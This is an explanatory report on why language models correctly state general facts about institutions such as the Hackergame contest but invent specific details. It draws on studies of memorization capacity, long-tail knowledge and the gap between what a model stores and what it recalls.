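# Why language models can state a fact about an institution but invent its details

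## A contest that models knew and puzzles that they invented

A large language model is a program that answers questions by generating text, drawing mostly on the text its developer trained it on. These models often describe an institution correctly in outline but get its details wrong. For example, a model may give the correct founding year and publisher of a law review, then cite an article that nobody wrote. Such errors are hard to catch because the false statement follows true ones and sounds just as confident.

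Hackergame is a hacking contest that the Linux User Group of the University of Science and Technology of China has run every year since 2014. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes how Li and a few colleagues asked new models the same question about Hackergame for three years. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in May 2024, knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, several models were listing real titles from several consecutive years of the contest.

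Hackergame is a capture-the-flag contest in which players score by finding and submitting the flag, a secret string hidden in each puzzle. Many players later post write-ups explaining how they solved the puzzles. One write-up, *CTF* (2021), reproduces the 2021 rules, under which individuals competed online for seven days on about 25 puzzles in four categories. That was the eighth contest, which is consistent with a start in 2014. The puzzles reward tricks such as cheating at a game. In Cyber Tic-Tac-Toe, from 2023, the computer always manages a draw against legal moves, but *玩汞活动记录 2023 Ver* (2023) describes winning by sending the server a move onto a square the computer had already taken.

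The titles are just as odd. *2022 USTC Hackergame WriteUp 0x03* opens with a list that includes 杯窗鹅影, roughly "cup, window, goose, shadow". This title plays on an old Chinese idiom about a man who mistakes the reflection of a bow in his cup for a snake, and on Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux. Nobody could work out the title just from knowing that USTC runs a hacking contest.

### What training puts into a model

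A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it computes a probability for every token that might come next at each position in an enormous body of text. The training program then calculates a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that does come next. Suppose the text is "Hackergame began in 2014", and "2014" is a single token. If the model gives "2014" a probability of 2 per cent after "Hackergame began in", the penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If the probability were 50 per cent, the penalty would be about 0.7. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

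Parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn the text so far into those probabilities. The models of known size that Li tested have between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Whatever a model retains about Hackergame is stored as small adjustments to a great many parameters, which the model also uses for everything else it can do. Training doesn't give it a list of facts or a separate copy of the text to consult later.

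Developers call this long first stage pretraining. It produces a program that continues any text in a likely way but is not yet an assistant, and may respond to a question by writing more questions. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and then on scores for answers it has generated itself. Post-training uses far less text and teaches comparatively few facts about the world. It mostly shapes how the model answers, including how readily it declines.

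To answer, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This process is the same whether or not the training text contained the answer. Either way, some tokens are more probable than others after the words "The 2019 puzzles included".

Closed-book recall means answering from a model's parameters alone, with no search engine or document to consult. Hackergame's players can use both. The 2024 contest had a quiz about the contest's own past, and one question asked which classroom had hosted the lecture on the eve of the 2015 contest. *HackerGame 2024 Writeup* (2024) reports that finding the answer, room 3A204, took a long Google search and the user group's website.

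That room number belongs to the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in text. Li describes the spread of knowledge on the web by Zipf's law. In the law's simplest form, the item at rank *r* appears about 1/*r* as often as the most common one. The name "Hackergame" appears in every write-up of every year, while a puzzle title appears mainly in write-ups of its own year, and the room number appears on perhaps a single page. A fact's mention frequency is how often that fact appears in the training text, which can be far less often than the name it concerns.

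In this report, a general fact is about an institution as a whole, such as that it exists, who runs it or when it began. A detail is a specific item that the institution contains, such as the title of one puzzle. A fabrication is a specific, plausible and false detail that a model gives as fact. Many papers use "hallucination" or "confabulation" for this. A model that lacks a detail could instead abstain, by answering "I don't know" or by declining to answer.

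### Twelve models and their lists

In the fullest version of the test, Li gave 12 models the same prompt, which asked for the names of specific puzzles in each year's contest. The paper describes the prompt but does not quote it. Li then checked the answers against the contest's official public write-up repositories and the repository that holds the contest's software.

| Model | Developer | Li's record of the answer |
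|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | Gave 2006 as the founding year and described offline finals; both wrong |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Admitted to no specific knowledge; described such contests in general |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Knew the university and the format; gave the same invented titles for nine different years |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | About 19 real titles for 2023, and real ones for 2021 and 2022 |
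| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | About six real titles a year for 2021–2023, with one likely fabrication |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No answer: the output ended while the model was still thinking |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | At least 16 titles for 2023, accepted as real; earlier years also accurate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Real titles for each year from 2018 to 2023 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | More than 30 titles for 2020–2023, mostly real, some under the wrong year |
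| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Correct founding year, 2014; invented titles |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Nine titles for 2023, accepted as real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Wrong founding year, 2018; mostly real titles for 2018–2024, some under the wrong year |

(Thinking, in the GPT-5 row, is text that a model generates to work towards an answer before giving it.)

GPT-4o listed the same five puzzles for every year from 2015 to 2023: "Hello World", "Maze", "Calculator", "Reverse Engineering" and "Quantum Computing". It did the same when Li tried again. All five are plausible for a hacking contest, but none was ever a Hackergame puzzle. Even a reader who had never heard of the contest could have become suspicious, since no organiser sets the same puzzles nine years running. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error is more troublesome because only someone with the official list would have noticed it. Among its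 real titles, the model included one from a "planet" series that seems to be invented, and the 2023 contest did have several puzzles with "Planet" in their names.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, shows the failure most clearly. It was the only one of the twelve models to date the contest correctly to 2014, but it then listed stock items from the genre, such as "classical cryptography" and "PWN intro" ("pwn" is hackers' slang for taking over a program). Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, got most of the titles right but put the founding in 2018. Li traces the wrong date to a renaming that year. The write-up repositories that Li lists also begin in 2018, so a model trained on them and little else about the contest would have no information about the earlier years, though this is a guess.

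Li concludes from the DeepSeek answer that models store general facts and details independently. The answers alone show only that a model can produce either one without the other. They do not show what the parameters held when the model got the titles wrong.

The table supports the conclusion that real titles became common among leading models between 2024 and 2026, at different times for different developers. It is weaker evidence for what Li also claims, that the change was sharp and dateable and that whatever brought the write-ups into training happened in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those two models come from different companies, and the table contains no earlier Claude model for comparison. OpenAI's next entry, GPT-5, returned no answer, so OpenAI's change could have come at any time in the nearly two years before GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still inventing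 titles in April 2026.

### How far to trust the case

Players' accounts of the contest support the main contrast. Most of the real titles in Li's table are English renderings of Chinese originals, and the originals appear in those accounts. *Hackergame 启动*, a write-up of the 2023 contest, has sections on 赛博井字棋 (Cyber Tic-Tac-Toe), 组委会模拟器 (Committee Simulator) and 奶奶的睡前 flag 故事 (Grandma's Bedtime flag Story). Claude 3.7 Sonnet named all three, and the last is too specific to guess from general knowledge of hacking contests.

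Li's checking looks loose in marginal cases. Li accepted the title "Komm süsser satisfiability" from Claude Opus 4.6, but *玩汞活动记录 2023 Ver* gives it as "Komm, süsser Flagge", as does Li's own entry for Kimi K2.6. Either the model got half the title right or someone garbled it in copying. Li was also inconsistent about the easy warm-up puzzle that opens each contest, accepting GPT-5.5's "Sign-In" as a real title for 2023 but dismissing DeepSeek V4 Pro's "check-in problem" as a generic trope. Both phrases translate 签到, the warm-up's title in 2021 and 2022. Judging by the players' write-up, the 2023 warm-up had a different name. DeepSeek V4 Pro arguably deserved some credit for this item and GPT-5.5 a little less.

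Some titles are also easier to guess than others. A puzzle about identifying travel photos returned as version 2.0 in 2022, 3.0 in 2023 and 4.0 in 2024. A model that had learned the 2022 list could guess the later titles by raising the version number, so a correct "Travel Photo 3.0" is weaker evidence of recall than a correct title that is a pun.

Li's prose and table disagree about two of the models. In the prose, Claude Opus 4.7 declines to answer, saying it lacks "reliable detailed memory", and GPT-5.5 uses up its output on thinking and returns nothing. In the table, both list real titles. Separate runs or differently worded prompts might explain this, but Li does not reconcile the two accounts. Haste may also have contributed. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the paper's code for a post on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and Li replied there that an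 AI agent and the coding tool Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no review before posting. Their criticism concerned the paper's main project, which uses 1,400 factual questions to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, and they did not test the Hackergame case.

The larger limitation is that the evidence comes from one contest, chosen by an author from the university that runs it. Familiarity helped with the checking, since an outsider would struggle to recognise an English rendering of a Chinese pun. But the choice was not random, and Li would probably not have opened a paper with Hackergame if every model had given the same answer. Hackergame is also unusually well documented for its size, because its organisers publish solutions in public repositories and its players blog about every puzzle. A local prize or a minor tribunal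 may have no comparable documentation, so the speed with which models learned Hackergame's titles is a poor guide to when, or whether, they will learn such an institution's details.

### Two meanings of "meta-knowledge"

Li calls the founding year a "meta-fact", and discussions of this failure often use "meta-knowledge" in the same way, to mean knowledge about an institution rather than knowledge of its contents. The word can also mean knowing what one knows, which is closer to what psychologists study as metacognition. A model can easily have one kind of meta-knowledge without the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro knew enough about the contest to date it to 2014, but gave no sign of recognizing the limits of its knowledge when it listed invented titles without a caveat. GPT-4 knew almost nothing about the contest and correctly reported that it had no specifics to give.

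This report uses "general fact" for the first meaning and "self-knowledge" for the second, a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it does not. Abstention is only indirect evidence of self-knowledge. A model might abstain because its computation detects that the detail is missing, or because post-training has made it cautious about obscure subjects in general. If both of Li's accounts of Claude Opus 4.7 are accurate, the model once declined to give titles that it could mostly produce on another occasion.

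Four explanations compete to account for a model that has the general fact and fabricates the details:

1. The details were never stored, because each appeared too rarely in the training text to leave a usable trace in the parameters.
2. The parameters do hold the details, but the question does not bring them out.
3. A familiar name passes for knowledge of what it covers, so that the model answers where an unfamiliar name would have led it to abstain.
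4. Developers train and grade models in ways that give a guess some chance of credit and an abstention none, so models learn to guess.

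## The first view: the details were never stored

On the first view, a model invents a puzzle title because training left no usable trace of the real one, so the most likely words are those that suit hacking contests in general. By this explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro invented a Hackergame puzzle called "classical cryptography" because it had nothing more specific to draw on, and it got the founding year right because more pages gave the year than the puzzle titles.

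### How much a model can hold

Information theory measures storage in bits. A fact that picks out one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits to store, so the result of a coin toss takes one bit and a choice among 100 university subjects takes about 6.6. Nobody can list everything in the training text of a commercial model, so researchers measure storage capacity by training small models on artificial data whose information content they know exactly.

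Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender at random and wrote them up in English sentences. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so it takes about 47.6 bits to specify one person's details, not counting the name. After training, Allen-Zhu and Li added up each model's penalty on the tokens that carry the facts and ignored filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from". The penalty would be the full 47.6 bits per person for a model that had learned nothing about individuals, and zero for a perfect model. The amount a model has stored is the difference between the full penalty and its actual penalty, summed over everyone.

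The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best of them stored 2 bits per parameter regardless of their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. With only 100 appearances, or "exposures", the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization with random sequences instead of sentences that state facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. One random sequence doesn't help a model predict another, so any success at prediction has to come from memory. As the dataset grew, the total that a model memorized rose to about 3.6 bits per parameter and then levelled off.

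The two estimates come from different materials and methods, but both put capacity at a few bits per parameter. Both also come from small models trained repeatedly on clean artificial data, so they are better read as upper limits than as descriptions of what a commercial model has retained from the web.

Even at the higher rate, a model can store far less than the text it is trained on. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text. Ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well, but by far less than a factor of two thousand, so the model can't store most of the specifics.

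Morris and colleagues also trained small models on real web text. The models memorized individual passages when the text fitted within their capacity. With more text, they retained less of any one passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. They suggest that a model without room for separate passages has to share information between them, and so learns general patterns. This is consistent with a model having a sound idea of what hacking contests are like but knowing no titles from this one.

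### Thirty titles in bits

The missing details would need little storage. Li puts a founding year at about 9 bits, because a year between 1500 and 2025 is one of roughly 500, and log₂ 500 is 8.97. A four-word puzzle title would take about 40 bits if each word had about 1,000 plausible alternatives. A good pun might take more, and a numbered sequel such as "Travel Photo 3.0" far less. At 40 bits each, thirty titles take 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, the length of a short text message.

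A plain shortage of space can't be the reason DeepSeek V4 Pro invented its list. At 2 bits per parameter, 1,200 bits occupy 600 parameters, or about one part in 12 million of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, enough at the same rate for more than two billion lists of thirty titles.

Too little repetition is a more likely explanation than too little storage. Suppose the most common fact on the web appears a billion times and the rest follow the simplest form of Zipf's law. The fact at rank ten million then appears 100 times, the lower of the two exposure levels that Allen-Zhu and Li tested. Ten million facts at 40 bits each come to 400 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. So well-repeated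 facts run out long before storage does. The billion is a guess, and real frequencies only roughly follow Zipf's law, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were ten times higher.

The rest of the model holds partly grammar, programming and its other abilities, and partly traces of an enormous number of facts that each appear once or twice. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how such rare facts affect the storage of others. They gave one eighth of the training tokens to a set of useful biographies, with 100 exposures each, and seven eighths to biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The models learned almost nothing about the 100 million, yet their capacity for the useful biographies fell to as little as a twentieth of what it had been without the other biographies. With 300 exposures of the useful biographies, capacity fell by a factor of three,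 and with 1,000 it fell by a factor of 1.3.

When the other seven eighths described only 1,000 people, over and over, the model stored the useful biographies with no loss. The harm comes from large numbers of facts that rarely repeat, which are common on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li mention product serial numbers as an example. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. They compare the marker to a web domain such as wikipedia.org, which suggests that where a detail appears matters as well as how often.

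*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes how this happens during training. On average, a fact's effect on the parameters is proportional to its share of the text. A common fact shifts the parameters in the same direction in batch after batch, but after a rare fact appears, many unrelated updates change the same parameters before it appears again. The survey calls this gradient dilution.

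Badhe and colleagues add a second reason. When the next words are a rare name, a model can often reduce its average penalty more by raising the probability of a common kind of continuation than by learning the name. In puzzle lists, for example, "reverse engineering" gains probability across thousands of contests, while a title that belongs to a single contest gains almost none. Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to produce a plausible substitute for the real title.

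The evidence so far comes from small models or from theory. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied larger models trained on real text. It found that the share of training text a model would repeat word for word rose with the model's size and with the number of times the text appeared in the training data. The share also rose with the length of the prompt, which makes it harder to conclude that a fact is missing when a model fails to answer a short question.

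### Counting the documents

The most direct evidence on mention frequency is a few years old and concerns models that are now outdated. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied models whose developers had published the training text. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then compared the counts with the models' accuracy on thousands of quiz questions.

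The largest model, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when the training text contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. The document counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something useful.

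Questions about rare facts don't appear to be inherently harder, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the pattern. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did the language models when Kandpal and colleagues gave them the right Wikipedia paragraph.

They also tested the cause directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy dropped steeply on questions that had once had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had only ever had a few, because the first model had already failed most of them. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of the text, and the second model trained for correspondingly fewer steps, which may explain a little of the drop. The result is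 still persuasive for well-documented facts, but the experiment could show very little about rare ones.

Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention a question's subject, whether or not they also mention the answer. Over all questions, this count tracked accuracy too. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, it had no relation to accuracy. Pages about Dante did not help a model learn a fact about him that they left out. By the same reasoning, another thousand pages that name Hackergame would not teach a model any of the puzzle titles unless the pages contained them.

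### Li's 1,400 questions

Outsiders can't count documents in the training text of most current models. Li's main project instead tests 201 models on 1,400 questions that range from very easy to nearly impossible.

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, and about four fifths of these turned out to be easy whatever difficulty Li asked for. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and are mostly about universities, journals, museums, bridges, sports clubs and towns. A further 345 require giving a named computer scientist's research field and one item connected with their work, such as a paper or an employer. Li wrote or collected the remaining 97 by hand.

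Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by giving them to six models of increasing size. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li discarded about 15 per cent of the candidate questions because a smaller model answered them correctly and a larger one did not. The table gives the accuracy of four other models of known size.

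| Tier | First model on the ladder to answer | Sample question | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Kimi K2, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway | 81% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 48% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 9% | 51% | 84% | 97% |
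| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 1% | 26% | 71% | 85% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 1% | 3% | 30% | 69% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1% | 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill | 1% | 1% | 6% | 12% |

The three larger models are nearly perfect on the first two tiers, while Gemma 3 already misses about half of the second. Accuracy then drops over the next few tiers, later in larger models. GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI doesn't disclose, scored 95 per cent on the fifth tier, 67 on the sixth and 20 on the seventh. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Li's questions are different, so the comparison is loose, but a model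 a million times smaller than that now correctly answers most questions about subjects like Lawrence Heritage State Park.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers as correct, wrong or a refusal. On the questions about researchers, it could also give half a mark for the right field without any supporting item. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, and a model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. After *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* flagged 131 questions in an earlier version, Li dropped 89 questions with ambiguous names or bad answers, leaving 1,311. That paper also found that an undisclosed scoring rule inflated Li's size estimates for closed models, and Li conceded in reply that the method can't reliably estimate those sizes. The scores themselves are more reliable than the size estimates.

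To relate scores to size, Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and count. With *N* as the number of parameters in billions, the line is

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ *N*.

A model with 10 billion parameters should therefore score about 40 per cent and one with a trillion about 72 per cent, a gain of roughly 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Li first excluded models that refused excessively or that post-training had damaged, which will have improved the fit.

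The slope largely follows from how Li built the tiers. By design, the smallest model on the ladder should answer one tier in seven, or 14 per cent, and Kimi K2.5, some 2,000 times larger, should answer five in seven, or 71 per cent. That is a rise of 57 points over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points for each, before anyone tests another model. But the design does not guarantee that models from 19 developers, with different training text and methods, will fall so close to one line. It is hard to see why they do unless size limits how obscure a fact a model can recall.

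Li's data support a limit on storage in two more ways. Between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Over the same period, scores on reasoning tests rose quickly without any growth in model size. Reasoning methods can be improved and reused, but storing a founding year still takes 9 bits. This result held up in all the alternative analyses in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*.

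The other evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Their scores correlated more strongly with the total number of parameters (R² of 0.67) than with the number used per token (0.41), as one would expect if the facts are spread over all of them. Part of that difference arises only because the number used per token hardly varies among the models Li tested. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar result in a controlled setting, where an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model of equal total size that used under 9 per cent of its parameters per token.

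Scores at the top of the scale need more caution. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 360 million parameters, scored 18 per cent on the seventh tier, almost level with GPT-5.5 and well ahead of Kimi K2. A model that small can't plausibly know that much about obscure researchers and Canadian hills. Half of that tier's questions are about researchers, and a model that never declines to answer can get half marks by naming a popular field each time. Li accepts that lucky guesses account for part of the seventh-tier scores.

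### Names, years and towns

Li looked at what makes facts about institutions and places easy or hard for models. Li measured a subject's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on it, and compared questions that ask for a name with questions that ask for a founding or opening year. The figures are the average share of models that answered correctly.

| Wikipedia editions | Questions | Name | Year | Difference |
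|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 0.299 | 0.259 | 0.040 |
| 6–15 | 127 | 0.614 | 0.533 | 0.081 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 0.728 | 0.473 | 0.255 |

Models do much better on the name than on the year for prominent subjects, but almost as badly on the name as on the year for obscure ones. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages mention a famous bridge by name, but few of them say when it opened.

The explanation is sensible, but the table supports it only weakly. The bottom row is based on 39 questions. Recognition of years also falls between the middle row and the bottom one, although extra mentions should raise it at least slightly. The drop may be due to chance or to the questions themselves. Famous old institutions often have several defensible founding dates. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* points out that Oxford received a royal charter in 1248 but that there is evidence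 of teaching there in 1096. A model could give a good answer to such a question and still be marked wrong.

Comparisons between kinds of institution support this view better. Li compared how often models recognised the founding years of each kind with what its prominence would predict. Recognition was 0.20 above the prediction for journals and 0.12 above for universities, but below it for museums (0.10), sports clubs (0.14), bridges (0.22) and towns (0.31). A journal's name appears with a date in every citation of its articles, while a town's name appears in weather reports, match results and timetables, and its founding date may appear in only one paragraph of its history.

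A journal citation often gives both the article's year and a volume number, from which a model could infer when the journal began. Volume 40 in 1987, for example, suggests a first volume in 1948. Some of the journals' advantage may therefore come from facts that a model can infer, which don't need to be repeated as often.

Li found a similar pattern among the computer scientists. A researcher's citation count, together with a related index, explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in how many models recognised them. Researchers attached to a widely used piece of software or with their own Wikipedia page did far better than their citations would predict, presumably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names. People with common East Asian names did about half as well as people with distinctive names, even when cited equally often. If ten researchers share a name, the text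 about each one does little to help a model learn the facts about any of them.

Li concludes from these results that a model's ability to recall a fact depends on how many documents state that fact and attach it clearly to the right name. Li never counted those documents, but inferred the role of mention frequency as the best explanation of the scores. Kandpal and colleagues did count them, for older models and easier questions, and reached the same conclusion. Together, the two studies make a good case that a fact itself has to appear often enough for a model to learn it, however famous its subject.

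That would also explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could know most of Hackergame's titles but not its founding year. General facts are usually easier for models to know than details because more pages repeat them, so a founding year that few pages repeat can be hard. The contest is also young, and in Li's data, models recognised 40 per cent of subjects founded between 1900 and 1950 but only 26 per cent of those founded since 2000.

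Between 37 and 47 per cent of the answers to Li's questions about years were wrong, compared with under 1 per cent for capitals. A model that has learned only that a museum is modern can still produce a plausible year, and readers can't tell from the form of the answer that it is a guess. The same is true of puzzle titles, since a list of five stock titles looks much like a list of five real ones.

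### When a model declines to answer

Li's scoring gives a refusal zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a cautious model can score badly on facts it could have produced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15 per cent of the questions and the newer one refused 85. The extra refusals probably explain the drop better than a loss of about 30 per cent of the older model's knowledge would.

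Li accepts the point and replies that scores for such models are lower bounds. Deducting marks for wrong answers would favor cautious models, and Li tried several deductions. The fit to the 93 open-weight models barely changed, but individual results changed considerably. With half a mark off for each wrong answer, the size Li infers for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion parameters to 916 billion. The figure for GPT-4.1, which almost never declines to answer, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.5 trillion. Li kept the version without deductions because it has no penalty to adjust.

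That reply is fair enough on scoring, but the first view has a deeper problem. Li partly concedes it by noting that nobody can tell from the answers whether a model that refuses still stores the facts. The same is true of wrong answers. Kandpal and colleagues and Li both measured what models said in response to a question. A model could fail to state a fact that appeared rarely in its training data either because training left no trace of it or because the trace was too faint for the question to bring out.

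## The second view: the details are stored but the question does not bring them out

On the second view, DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters could have contained real Hackergame titles even though Li's prompt drew out invented ones. Testing this requires a way to detect a stored fact without asking an ordinary question about it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the passage that originally stated the fact, cut off just before the crucial words, and checking whether the model supplies them. If it does, but then fails on plain questions about the same fact, they attribute the failure to recall rather than storage. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but can't recall.

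### Ten questions for each fact

For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to answer "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" may never have learned the connection, or it may have learned it but recall it only when asked where Oasis first played.

To find out how often each of these happens, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked facts that the preceding words didn't give away, wrote the questions and checked them with Google Search. If any question about a fact had more than one good answer, Calderon and colleagues dropped the fact. Each remaining fact has ten questions. For Oasis, they would look like this:

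| Purpose | Questions | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The passage up to the club's name, either to continue or with a question about the club at the end |
| Knowledge, direct | 2 | Only a question asking for the club, once in Wikipedia's wording and once in everyday wording |
| Knowledge, reverse | 2 | Only a question asking for the band, in the same two wordings |
| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions again, each with four options |

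"Direct" means that the answer comes second in the source text, as the club does here. The passages average a little over 100 words.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. (GPT-5 agreed with its marking on 98 per cent of a sample.) With *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers, the grade for a question is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

which leaves out the few answers that were vague or only partly right. A model passes a question if *g* is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. The encoding tasks always run with thinking switched off, so that a model can't pass by working the answer out. The knowledge questions run both with and without thinking.

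### What the models held and what they could produce

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The table sorts the 2,150 facts by how six of those models handled them. It leaves out facts that a model knew with thinking but did not encode, which made up at most 1 per cent of the total for any of the six.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | Known only with thinking | Known without thinking |
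|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85% | 13% | <1% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 18% | 18% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% |

The smallest model failed to encode most of the facts, which fits the first view well. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 and 98 per cent, but without thinking they encoded yet failed to recall 34 and 26 per cent of all the facts. With thinking, those figures dropped to 12 and 11 per cent. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20 per cent of the facts it did not encode.

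Calderon and colleagues also ranked the facts by how many people view their Wikipedia pages and compared the most popular fifth with the rarest fifth. GPT-5 encoded 98.4 per cent of the popular facts and 90.7 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of 7.6 points before rounding. Among the facts it encoded, it could recall 77.8 per cent of the popular ones without thinking but only 52.9 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of 24.9 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models have stored most of these rare facts and mainly have trouble recalling them. In Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the encoding gap was larger than the recall gap, at 24.5 points against 15.1, so the capacity account still explains much of the difficulty small models have with rare facts.

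Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text, and even the bottom fifth of these facts come from Wikipedia, so the result may not hold for rarer material.

### Questions that run backwards

Models often learn a fact in one direction only. After training on "A is B", a model may fail to answer "What is B?", which Berglund and others named the reversal curse. This may result from how models are trained. The sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to produce "Boardwalk" after words about Oasis, but not to produce "Oasis" after words about the Boardwalk.

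In WikiProfile, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83 per cent of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. With four options to choose from, it did better on the reverse questions than the direct ones, passing 91 per cent of the reverse pairs and 86 per cent of the direct pairs. Blind choice can't explain the multiple-choice scores, because Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that the right answer took each position twice in eight tries. A model that always picked the first option would score 25 per cent and fail.

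Calderon and colleagues infer that models hold the association in both directions but can't produce the answer in one of them. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for general readers, state that the reversal curse "is a recall problem". The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish that. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can use the forward association, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, to choose it, even if it holds no link from the club to the band. The result does show that the parameters contain the fact in some form, and that a question can fail to bring it out because it asks for the association in reverse.

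The reversal curse could matter for questions about institutions. Citations usually put an article's title before the journal's name, so a request for articles from a particular law review requires the model to go from journal to title, against the order of most text that connects them. Hackergame write-ups tend to name the contest before the puzzles, so the reversal curse is a less likely explanation for the invented puzzle titles.

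### A lenient test and a strict one

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but it must pass four questions to count as knowing the fact. This difference would produce a gap even if recall were no harder than reproduction. Suppose that a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each question of either kind, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent, a gap of 33 points. GPT-5's actual gap, between 95 and 62 per cent, is almost exactly the same size.

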